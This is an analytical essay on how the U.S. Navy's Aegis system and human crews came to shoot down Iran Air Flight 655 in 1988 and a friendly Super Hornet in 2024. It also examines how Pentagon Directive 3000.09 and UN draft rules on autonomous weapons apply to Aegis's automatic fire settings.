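The investigation gives several figures for the time Rogers had to decide. Crowe put it at under five minutes from when Rogers learned of the threat. Fogarty measured about three minutes and 40 seconds from then until Rogers's decision. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, thought the real decision took less than a minute, because Rogers was busy with the gunboats for most of the remaining time.

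Crist and Crowe also disagreed about whether the descent reports mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that altitude alone would have settled the decision, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack. He argued that Rogers would have had to treat the track the same way even if nobody had called it an F-14. This makes the first label more important than the later mistakes, because a crew needs evidence to clear an aircraft it has assumed to be an enemy, and this crew had little time to find any.

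Rogers gave the order at about 10:24:05 and turned the firing key. The sailor supervising the missile system asked for spoken confirmation of the order, got it from the air warfare coordinator and pressed "firing authorize". According to Dotterway, that sailor began the launch sequence 14 seconds after Rogers turned the key, and the first missile left three seconds later. It hit the airliner at 10:24:43. If Rogers turned the key as he gave the order, the crew had about 21 seconds after launch to abort, but still thought they were shooting at a fighter.

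### What the investigation says about settings and doctrine

The 1988 release does not give the engagement setting for the ship's missiles. The launch sequence fits Manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM but not Auto-Special, since people had to act before the missiles launched. The settings may have had different names and divided the work differently in 1988.

The "Combat Systems Doctrine" section is blank in the 1988 release. The fuller copy restores much of it, so parts of some real Aegis doctrine statements are public, but none of them is an engagement statement. The censor removed the first item on the list, which may have covered weapons, since no other item does.

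One identification statement, HIFASTTHR, labeled unidentified air tracks "assumed enemy" if they were moving at 1,150 to 2,200 knots at 55,000 feet or higher. An operator following a written order gave that label to Flight 655, which never exceeded about 385 knots or 13,500 feet and so could not have triggered this rule.

Two other statements were written to alert the crew to inbound air tracks, one at 45 to 55 miles and the other at 15 to 30 miles. Flight 655 passed through the second band and at least part of the first, but the investigation found that no target triggered an alert during the engagement. The actual statements may have had conditions that the summary omits, or the crew may not have activated them. The published rule and flight data are not enough for an outsider to predict reliably what Aegis would do.

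The investigation gives the setting of one weapon, the working Phalanx gun, which was in automatic anti-air mode with "hold fire" on. The ship's standing orders let only the captain and the tactical action officer release weapons.

### The computer's part in the mistake

Many people initially suspected Aegis. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had worried for weeks about the system's reputation before leaked findings blamed the crew. Crowe then wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate, but that it "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Command and Decision for information.

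Singer blamed excessive trust in the computer. In his account, the ship was in Semi-Automatic, the computer displayed the airliner as an F-14, and none of the 18 people on the command crew would challenge it. The investigation contradicts most of this. A sailor announced that the aircraft was an F-14, a crew member typed in the F-14 tag, and at least one officer suggested that it was an airliner. The accurate data that Singer says the crew ignored were also in the computer. Singer gives no source for the Semi-Automatic setting, though the launch sequence is consistent with it.

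He also says that the Vincennes could fire without seeking permission from more senior officers because the Navy had such confidence in Aegis. But Rogers asked his superior to agree before he fired, and the rules of engagement gave every captain authority to act in self-defense.

The officer who advised Rogers on air threats seems to have trusted people over data. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". His console had an altitude readout, and Crist faulted him for not checking it.

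Singer's concern applies better to the Sides, which did not have Aegis. Its captain, David Carlson, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. According to Cox, he did not tell the Vincennes crew because he assumed that their Aegis radar gave them a better picture than he had. The "F-14" tag may have had a similar effect on the Vincennes, since a sailor's mistake, once displayed on the large screens, may have looked like an identification made by the system.

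"Performed as designed" is also a limited defense, because the design made some of these mistakes easier to make. Operators had to move the IFF range gate by hand, Aegis changed track numbers without an alert, and the large screens could not show altitude in real time. In the same endorsement, Crowe asked for more work on how Aegis presents information during rapid decisions. The evidence indicates that the sensors were accurate and that a person decided to fire, but also that the displays could have been more helpful.

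### Would a doctrine statement have fired?

Scharre argues that a well-written doctrine statement should not have fired on Flight 655. The invented statement with the 5,000-foot altitude limit can test this, using the tapes from about 12 nautical miles:

| Condition | Flight 655 |
|---|---|
| Identity is "hostile" | Unclear: "unknown assumed enemy", then tagged "F-14" |
| Speed is at least 400 knots | Not met: 380 |
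| Altitude is 5,000 feet or less | Not met: 12,370 |
| Range is 15 nautical miles or less | Met: 12 |
| Bearing is between 030° and 120° | Not met: between 010° and 018° |
| No valid reply to an encrypted IFF query | Met: an airliner cannot give one |

The computer would have held fire even if someone had labeled the plane hostile. The spoken reports of descent would have made no difference, because the computer would have used its own altitude data, and even the false figure of 7,800 feet was above the limit.

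A broader hypothetical rule gives the opposite result. Suppose it engages any closing track within 20 nautical miles that is labeled "unknown assumed enemy" or worse, is flying at 350 knots or more, and has sent no valid encrypted reply. Flight 655 met all those conditions at 20 miles, flying at 360 knots. Under Auto-Special with the key at green, the ship would have fired more than a minute before Rogers did. The standing order labeled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so this rule would have endangered any fast Iranian airliner approaching the ship.

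Scharre is right about the first rule, but much of his argument depends on the word "well-written". The right altitude limit depends on the threat. The Navy had sent the Vincennes mainly to counter Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which fly low, so a low limit would have suited that mission. A captain worried about bombs from an F-14 would want a much higher limit. After the shootdown, Fogarty proposed telling Iran that American forces would presume aircraft harmless only above 25,000 feet. A doctrine statement with that limit would not have protected Flight 655, which had clearance to climb only to 14,000 feet.

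### Changes to displays and training

Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF range gate follow the selected track. Crowe suggested also showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

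The display changes were sensible, but whether they would have saved the airliner depends on whether Crist or Crowe was right. If the descent reports were pivotal, an upward arrow on the captain's screen might have prevented the shot. If Crowe was right, Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft closing on his ship and would probably have fired.

Other recommendations dealt with the watch team. Rogers had moved much of the responsibility for the air picture to an officer who also had to report by radio to the task force commander. The official air warfare coordinator had not finished qualifying and acted largely as a console operator. Fogarty wanted the coordinator's position strengthened and the radio job given to someone else. He also suggested flying some target drones on airliner-like routes, with matching transponder codes, during live missile exercises so that crews would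 have to practice holding fire as well as shooting.

Nobody was punished. Crist had issued a letter of censure to Rogers's air warfare adviser, but Carlucci ordered its withdrawal.

Fogarty also asked for research into stress on the crews of ships like the Vincennes. In 1990 the Navy began Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a program that studied air defense teams in simulators and developed team training and prototype displays. One prototype plotted a track's altitude history and listed evidence for and against treating it as a threat. A display like that would have shown Flight 655's climb as a rising line and put its civilian transponder code beside the reasons for suspecting it. Even if the prototype worked in a simulator, that would not show that it reached Aegis ships or that a captain in a gunfight would have looked at it.

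## USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, 2024

In the early hours of December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. One missile destroyed a jet after its two aviators ejected, and both survived. The other missed a second jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The Vincennes's crew had made a similar mistake 36 years earlier when they misread accurate computer data about the airliner, but the Gettysburg's crew had much worse data.

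The Navy released its 152-page investigation on December 4, 2025, along with reports on three other accidents from the Truman's deployment. The Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of the four, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

### Seven days out of 45

The Gettysburg's captain was the strike group's air defense commander, responsible for protecting the group from missiles and aircraft. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, the ship had just gone through a long modernization and was the most advanced working cruiser of its class.

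The Gettysburg's crew had little practice with the jets they were protecting. In the 45 days before the shootdown, the cruiser operated with the strike group on only seven. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, quotes the investigation's finding that the ship was with the group for 23% of flying days in the first three months. Before the deployment, the Navy had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of oilers, the ships that refuel others at sea.

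The cruiser's crew also missed much of the planning for the group's first strike on the Houthis. Members of the air wing could not recall anyone from the air defense commander's team attending the rehearsal meeting. According to Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, the Gettysburg's crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand targets to each other. Some of the watch team did not know when the jets would leave or how they would return.

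Officers on the Truman controlled the fighters and knew where they were, while the Gettysburg's captain controlled missile defense. Before the Gettysburg fired at the jets, the two crews depended on radio calls and data links to share what they knew.

### The night of December 21 to 22

Most of the times below come from Shukla's summary of the investigation. They are in Zulu time (UTC), three hours behind Yemen, which is why some accounts date the shootdown to December 21.

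| Zulu time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | Defensive fighters take off. |
| 17:11 | An E-2D Hawkeye radar plane takes off and starts the Cooperative Engagement Capability, the network for pooling radar measurements. |
| 18:15 | The Gettysburg's crew reports losing Link 16. |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft take off. |
| 18:21 | The E-2D's crew reports three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away and sends fighters to intercept them. |
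| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons. The E-2D's crew tracks eight more threats, and some strike jets join the defense. |
| 21:51 | All the strike aircraft are back on the carrier. Two fighter patrols, the tankers and the E-2D are still flying. |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg's radar detects two incoming tracks. |
| 23:24 | The Gettysburg's crew announces an engagement by radio and fires the first missile. |
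| About 40 seconds later | The Gettysburg fires the second missile. |

Air Force Times puts the two launches at 23:25 to 23:26, a minute or so later.

The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night, a U.S. official told TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*). The Houthis had responded sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The captain was surprised to learn that strike jets were staying airborne as defensive fighters, and he called his superiors to raise concerns.

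By 23:23 observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The strike aircraft had, but patrol aircraft and tankers were still in the air. The jet the ship shot down was a tanker, a Super Hornet carrying fuel for other aircraft. It was flying at 300 knots and 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second jet was 5 nautical miles behind it at 5,000 feet.

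Just before the tracks appeared, the Gettysburg had been landing its own helicopter. Sailors reduce the SPY-1 radar's coverage during such a landing because its beams can harm the helicopter. The E-2D's radar was also having problems. The cruiser's crew therefore had a poorer view of the approaching jets and may have seen them as new tracks with no history. According to Shukla, the helicopter was still close by when the ship fired, and nobody had warned its crew about the engagement.

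### Faults in the identification systems

The Gettysburg's crew had three electronic ways to recognize a friendly jet: IFF, position reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and the Cooperative Engagement Capability. All three had known problems before that night.

The worst problems were with Mode 5, the encrypted form of IFF that American military aircraft use. In the week before the shootdown, Mode 5 failed an average of 11 times a day, according to the watch officer's logbook. It failed five more times in the last five hours. The crew reset the system each time but did not report the failures to the strike group, whose standing orders required every American unit to have fully working IFF. The symptoms included old IFF data staying on the screen and Mode 5 replies failing to appear, according to The War Zone.

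The Link 16 outage lasted from about 18:00 until just after 21:00, according to Air Force Times, so the link was apparently back before the shootdown. The jets' position reports may still not have been reaching the crew's screens, since the investigation lists a problem with those reports among the ship's deficiencies.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, offered an explanation in the Station HYPO post months before the Navy released its findings. He wrote that software faults in Command and Decision held up Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare reports. By his account, one operator recognized the jet from its radar signal and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer. Another operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply before the helicopter landing. When the jet reappeared on radar afterward, someone labeled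 it a "vampire", the Navy's term for an incoming missile.

Eyer did not name his sources, so his details about individual operators should be treated with caution, but the investigation supports his broader point that IFF and the Link 16 position reports were faulty. The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but its account includes the IFF malfunction. It may have meant that no hardware broke.

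These faults also expose a weakness in the automatic IFF check before each missile shot. The check has to allow the shot when it gets no reply, because an enemy missile never replies. If the ship's equipment loses the reply from a friendly jet with a working transponder, the check treats the jet like a missile. The broken transponder in the earlier invented example affected one aircraft, but a fault on the ship can remove this protection from every friendly aircraft at once.

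### What the watch team believed

A new team had taken over in the combat information center while the jets were returning to the carrier. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. They saw the Super Hornets as unknown contacts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 approaching tracks are friendly aircraft and 10 are missiles. When IFF is working, the crew sees a valid reply from 95% of the friendly aircraft and from none of the missiles. That leaves 4.5 friendly aircraft and 10 missiles silent, so a silent track is 69% likely to be a missile. When IFF is down, all 100 tracks are silent, and a silent track is only 10% likely to be a missile. A silent track looks the same on the screen in both cases. A crew that wrongly thinks IFF is working will badly overestimate the danger, and if it also thinks every friendly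 aircraft has landed, it will be almost certain that the track is a missile.

The crew's orders may have made this worse. Eyer wrote that with the strike group under attack, its ships had to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. If so, the Super Hornets were in much the same position as Flight 655, which a standing order had labeled an assumed enemy before anyone had evidence against it.

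The investigation found that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly. The first jet's speed and altitude were plausibly among them, since 300 knots at 2,000 feet is slow and high for a sea-skimming missile. Eyer also says that someone on the carrier announced over the air defense radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

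Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense reports that they faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. That criticism fits the Gettysburg better than the Vincennes, whose captain might have held fire if he had relied on the computer more. But a crew cannot easily tell during an attack whether it is relying on the system too much or too little. The Gettysburg's watch team could have known only if somebody had told them about the IFF failures.

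### The chance to stop the second missile

The strike group's admiral and his staff supervised the Gettysburg through command by negation, so they were in effect on the loop for its captain's decisions.

According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigation found that the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet. It also found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

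This seems a little harsh for the second shot alone. The launches were only about 40 seconds apart, and in that time someone on the carrier would have had to doubt the first engagement, check the track and reach the cruiser by radio. The delay afterward is much harder to defend. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the group had identified as an enemy missile. The battle watch captain, who could have intervened on the admiral's behalf, still let almost five minutes pass without a cease-fire order.

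At one launch every 40 seconds, the Gettysburg could have fired about seven more missiles in five minutes. It fired none, even though its crew had targeted a third jet. The public accounts do not establish whether someone recognized the mistake or the crew held fire for another reason.

The second missile's motor had burned out, and it probably ran out of energy as the jet accelerated away. The Washington Times says the missile "deactivated before impact", which could suggest the crew aborted it, but no published account mentions an abort order.

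### What the record says about the setting

No public account of the investigation specifies which Aegis setting the Gettysburg's crew was using. The published details suggest that a person decided on each shot. Shukla reports that the anti-air warfare coordinator, the tactical action officer and the captain were involved. The crew announced over the radio that it was engaging a particular track, then fired in what it considered self-defense. A similar sequence followed for the second jet.

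That would fit Manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM. The 40 seconds between launches does not rule out any of the three, because the second jet was about a minute's flight behind the first and the crew may have been waiting for it to come closer.

Auto-Special is harder to rule out completely, because a captain can also "decide to engage" by activating an automatic statement or ordering the Fire Inhibit Switch to green. But separate announcements for separate tracks would be an odd way to describe either action, and there is no positive evidence of automatic fire. The evidence therefore does not support citing the shootdown as a case of Aegis firing by itself.

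Human approval did not protect the jets, because the captain approved the shots based on a false tactical picture. A doctrine statement could have failed for the same reason. If the crew had labeled the tanker hostile, it would have met the identity, altitude and IFF conditions of the hypothetical statement described earlier. But the tanker was flying at 300 knots, below the statement's 400-knot minimum, so the computer would not have fired.

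Speed and altitude limits protect a mislabeled aircraft only if they happen to exclude it, so a small change to the rule can remove that protection. A crew that also worried about slower missiles might lower the minimum speed to 250 knots, and the tanker would then match if it was within the statement's range and sector. The second jet might have matched even the original rule once its pilot lit the afterburners to escape, though by then a missile was already on its way.

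### Repairs and retraining

A Navy official told reporters in December 2025 that the Gettysburg's IFF fault was "across the board" and not just a problem with cruisers. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting by then, and the Navy had found several Aegis software problems that put their crews at risk.

The Navy said it had spent over $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies in Aegis. That figure covers more than IFF, and the official said the software work was still under way. Eyer had complained that the Navy delivers Aegis software with faults it does not disclose to crews, and that engineers had known about the problem with electronic warfare messages since 2021. If he is right, telling crews about known faults would add little to the cost of the repairs. An operator who knew that button-press reports could get stuck would have had a reason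 to speak up.

The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, led by the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, but has published little about their content. The investigators recommended sending their report to dozens of units and commands, and the Navy set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to bring the lessons of such accidents into training. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had not properly assessed the combined risk from the strike group's equipment problems and lack of proficiency.

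Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg that night, left the ship on January 30, 2025. Some reports say he was "relieved", but the Navy also uses that word for routine changes of command. Officials said at the time that the change was on schedule, according to Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025). The Navy later said it had taken "accountability actions" but refused to say what they were or whom they affected.

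Shukla's August 2026 analysis suggests that better software would fix only part of the problem. He argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work, and that known faults in IFF and data links call for tighter control from above. He also thinks one commander should control both the fighters and the ships' missiles. Central approval for every shot would be too slow against some of the missiles that ships faced in the Red Sea, but a strike group could require it only for tracks as slow and high as the tanker, or while a ship's IFF is down. In the second case, the admiral's staff would have to know that the IFF was down, and the Gettysburg's crew had not told them.

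## How U.S. policy on autonomous weapons treats systems like Aegis

Under the Pentagon's definitions, the Gettysburg's shots were semi-autonomous if a person chose each target and autonomous if Auto-Special fired them. The definitions come from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main U.S. policy on weapons that can select their own targets. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012, based on a draft by Scharre's working group, and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not mention Aegis, so classifying the ship's four settings requires some interpretation.

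### Sorting the four settings

The 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, had "a human operator" instead. Dropping "human" changed little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning their design must let operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon has failed. This is roughly what people mean by "on the loop".

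A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The computer may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to shoot at. If a sailor picks a track and the computer launches at the best moment, the weapon is still semi-autonomous, even though no one pressed the fire button.

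Under the directive, a particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific target group, but a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of aircraft, is not. A doctrine statement describes a class, so approving one does not amount to selecting the targets in advance. A ship firing under Auto-Special is therefore selecting its own targets, even though its crew wrote the rule.

The Dahlgren demonstration is a harder case because the tactical action officer turned the key with one known track on the screen, which looks a lot like selecting a target. But the definition depends on what the system can do once active, and with the key at green, the system could have gone on to fire at a second matching track that nobody had considered.

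Manual and Semi-Auto are semi-autonomous. Auto SM almost certainly is too, though the public description mentions only a "positive action" before launch. That action probably approves one particular track, in which case a person has selected the target.

Auto-Special is operator-supervised because the crew has the Fire Inhibit Switch and an abort button. It is less clear that the crew could always use them "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a jet is close, they might have only seconds to use either one. Stopping the second missile would be soon enough in some raids, but if the target is an airliner, the crew would have to stop the first.

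These labels describe individual settings, but the Pentagon approves whole weapon systems. For approval purposes, the directive treats a system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. Aegis would therefore count as autonomous even on a ship whose captain never activates Auto-Special.

### The exception for defending ships and bases

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before its formal development and again before forces receive it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the head of research before development and the head of acquisition before forces receive the weapon.

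The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons used for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on staffed bases, or on ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets. This could almost describe Auto-Special, which crews include in their saturation packages to defend against such attacks. But the exemption's limits leave it unclear whether some uses of the setting qualify.

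The directive takes its definition of "materiel" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. The word ordinarily means equipment, which would include a piloted fighter as well as a missile. On that reading, a captain could put crewed aircraft under Auto-Special and stay within the exception. The mixed arrangement that Scharre described, with aircraft under Auto SM, would then be more cautious than the policy requires.

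The policy does not define "local" or set a distance for it. The exception includes "networked" defense, so a cruiser can presumably protect a carrier using another ship's radar data. The land-attack missiles that the Carney shot down in October 2023 were apparently heading for Israel, so automatic fire at them would have been hard to describe as local defense of the ship. There is no evidence that the Carney's crew used Auto-Special that day.

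The directive does not define "time-critical" either. A sea-skimming missile that leaves the crew 19 seconds to launch clearly qualifies. A single aircraft that has been on the screen for ten minutes probably doesn't, unless it suddenly becomes dangerous.

A separate exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels has fewer conditions. An operator must still supervise the weapon and the targets must still be materiel, but the text does not require a local, time-critical or saturation attack. Taken literally, the policy would give the Navy more freedom to use automatic fire to defend a drone boat than to defend a destroyer and its crew.

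The limits apply at sea as well as during development. The senior officers commanding American forces in each region must ensure that nobody uses an exempt weapon for a non-exempt purpose without specific approval. A captain's permission to activate doctrine would not change what the policy allows.

### What the exception leaves in place

Exempt weapons still need legal reviews, realistic testing and trained operators. Displays must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. An Aegis crew needs this information when some tracks are under Auto SM and others are under Auto-Special. The Pentagon must also document that a weapon qualifies for the exemption, once before development and again before fielding. It does not seem to have published any such document for Aegis.

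These rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, so they apply to the Gettysburg whichever setting its crew used. One rule requires "transparent feedback on system status". A watch team that did not know its IFF had failed was not getting that feedback from either the equipment or the people it relieved. The directive lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure, so an incident blamed on the crew would still fall under the policy.

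The exemption matters for Aegis even though the Navy first deployed the system 29 years before the directive existed. A modified version of an old autonomous weapon needs senior review unless it qualifies for an exemption. Lockheed Martin plans to update the Aegis software every six months, and without the exemption the Navy could face frequent arguments about whether each update required approval from the Pentagon's leadership. The Navy must still test changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features.

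It is unclear how the directive applies to doctrine statements. A weapon that has passed senior review must be reviewed again if its algorithms or intended targets change enough. A new set of doctrine statements could arguably count as such a change, but the directive has no provision for rules that a crew writes. The Navy presumably treats them as a way of using the weapon rather than a change to it, because sending every ship's statements to the Pentagon for review would be impractical. But a crew's choice of altitude limit can affect the safety of a passing airliner as much as a change that Lockheed Martin makes to the software.

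### No requirement for a person in the loop

American policy does not require a person to approve every shot, nor does it ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe otherwise. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that U.S. policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to "a number of news reports." Lawfare, a site on national security law, found the same misperception inside the Defense Department.

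The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum level and does not use the phrase "in the loop". Under Auto-Special, they can exercise that judgment by writing a rule, testing it, and deciding when to turn it on. The ship-defense exception gives easier treatment to weapons that fire without approval, so it would make little sense if a person had to approve each shot.

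The policy also allows weapons outside the exceptions if the senior officials approve them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, covers a later act of Congress on notification of these waivers.

According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report cited by Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through the review. That could mean that the review discouraged developers, that the Pentagon had few such weapons, or that the exceptions covered the ones it had. The public record isn't good enough to choose between these explanations.

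Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the policy from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the weapons' ethical, legal and security risks.

### The update ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), it gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The 90 days ended on September 3, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also put the deadline in early September. Tan's (2026) *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still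 treated the update as pending in late July.

By early December there seemed to be no public report of a new text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without publicizing it. It is therefore uncertain whether the 2023 definitions and the ship-defense exception are still in force, so it helps to give the year when citing them. A new version might also be issued under the name "Department of War," which the department has used as a secondary name since September 2025.

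The dispute leading up to the memorandum was mostly about commercial AI models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. An update written with that dispute in mind could easily leave the ship-defense exception unchanged.

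A broader definition of a weapon would affect Aegis more. *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Command and Decision already does much of this. If the Pentagon adopted this definition, it might also have to consider the network through which ships share identification rules, since one ship's rule can trigger another ship's automatic fire.

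### Ship defense in the UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. An expert group has been drafting possible rules, and in November 2026 a review conference in Geneva considered what to do with them.

The conference produced no binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start negotiating a set of rules failed. Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language.

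Aegis barely appears in the group's recent documents. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists no American working paper for 2026, and the December 2025 draft rules do not name any weapon. The American position on control in general is clearer. WILPF, a women's peace organization that campaigns against autonomous weapons, reports that the U.S. delegation refused to accept the term "human control" at the March 2026 session. That is consistent with Directive 3000.09, which calls for human judgment. An Aegis captain exercises judgment over an Auto-Special shot by activating the rule, but "control" could imply more than that.

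Türkiye came closer to discussing ship defense. In a United Nations transcript, its delegate referred to autonomous functions that stay within parameters a person has already authorized, "including for self-protection and navigation", and said that nobody should read the draft as requiring constant, direct human control of a weapon. A country could make almost the same argument for Auto-Special.

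### Whether the draft rules would permit Auto-Special

The December 18, 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The American definition lacks "identify". According to Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament program, the chair put the word back and added a sentence to keep it from narrowing the definition. Under that sentence, a weapon still counts even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets, so the Navy could not exclude Auto-Special because sailors wrote its rule.

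The definition covers what a weapon can do, and an Aegis crew can either label a track "hostile" manually or have a rule do it. The Navy might have a better argument if a sailor had to label each track before the ship could fire, because a person would then have identified it.

If Auto-Special is covered, the draft's main safeguards would apply to it. They give no numbers, and nearly all of them match something an Aegis crew can already do:

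| Proposed safeguard | How a crew could follow it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | Set speed, altitude and identity conditions | A mislabeled jet may meet them all |
| Limit the duration | Activate the statement only during an alert | Alerts may be long or frequent |
| Limit the area to a defined perimeter | Set a maximum range and a sector | The perimeter moves with the ship |
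| Limit the number of automatic engagements | Turn the key to red after a set number of shots | A low limit could leave the ship open to the rest of a raid |
| Allow timely deactivation | Use the key or the abort button | The crew may have only seconds |
| Attack only military objects | Write conditions that exclude airliners | The conditions depend on accurate data and a careful author |

The draft would therefore probably permit Auto-Special with a narrow rule against sea-skimming missiles. A broad rule, such as the hypothetical one that would have fired on Flight 655, would be much harder to justify. That rule could have met the limits on area and duration, but it would have had no good way to restrict fire to military objects.

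Most of the safeguards in the table are things that countries "should" do, but the draft's prohibitions are stronger. One forbids using an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the laws of war require. Under this rule, the ship's testing would be important evidence for an Aegis captain, although a few days of watching live traffic would reveal little about rare combinations of faults.

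The draft is looser on supervision than the U.S. exception for ship defense. It calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself, so a weapon with a self-destruct timer might comply with nobody watching it. The U.S. exception requires a design that lets operators intervene. Neither text sets a minimum amount of time that operators must have to intervene.

The wording of the December version may have changed, since the expert group has a newer draft dated June 5, 2026. The December version also allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later. Countries with Aegis ships could use that clause to seek an exclusion for ship defense, and they would have to settle whether it covers defense against missiles only or against crewed aircraft as well.

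## Is Aegis a model for controlling autonomous weapons?

Aegis crews can already do most of what the UN draft asks for, which raises the question of whether militaries should control other weapons the way the Navy controls Aegis. Scharre went to Dahlgren partly to answer it. He left believing that the Navy had learned to run a complex and dangerous automated weapon with few accidents, but he doubted that its methods would work for a weapon that nobody supervises.

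The case for Aegis rests on five premises:

1. A doctrine statement records what the captain wants, so the computer carries out a decision that a responsible person has already made.
2. The ship's own crew writes the statements for a particular deployment and tests them where the ship will operate.
3. Crews seldom activate automatic fire, and only the captain, or an officer with the captain's written authority, may do it.
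4. People can stop a launch with a hardware switch that software cannot override.
5. Crews use the system constantly at sea and so learn how it behaves.

If all of these hold, a weapon can pick its own targets for a while and still be under human control. Galluch described the aim as making sure "there is a conscious decision to fire a weapon", and under Auto-Special the captain makes that decision before the target appears. This kind of control does not guarantee accuracy, since the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg both consciously decided to fire and were wrong.

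### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Much of the support for these premises comes from a comparison with the Army's Patriot system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The most useful inside account is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of what went wrong.

In March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was coming in to land, killing both men aboard. The computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet was not sending an IFF signal, and the battery could not have read one because nobody had loaded the codes. A British inquiry cited in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) found that the computer's criteria were also a cause, because they covered anti-radiation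 missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have. An Aegis doctrine review board exists to adjust such criteria before a deployment.

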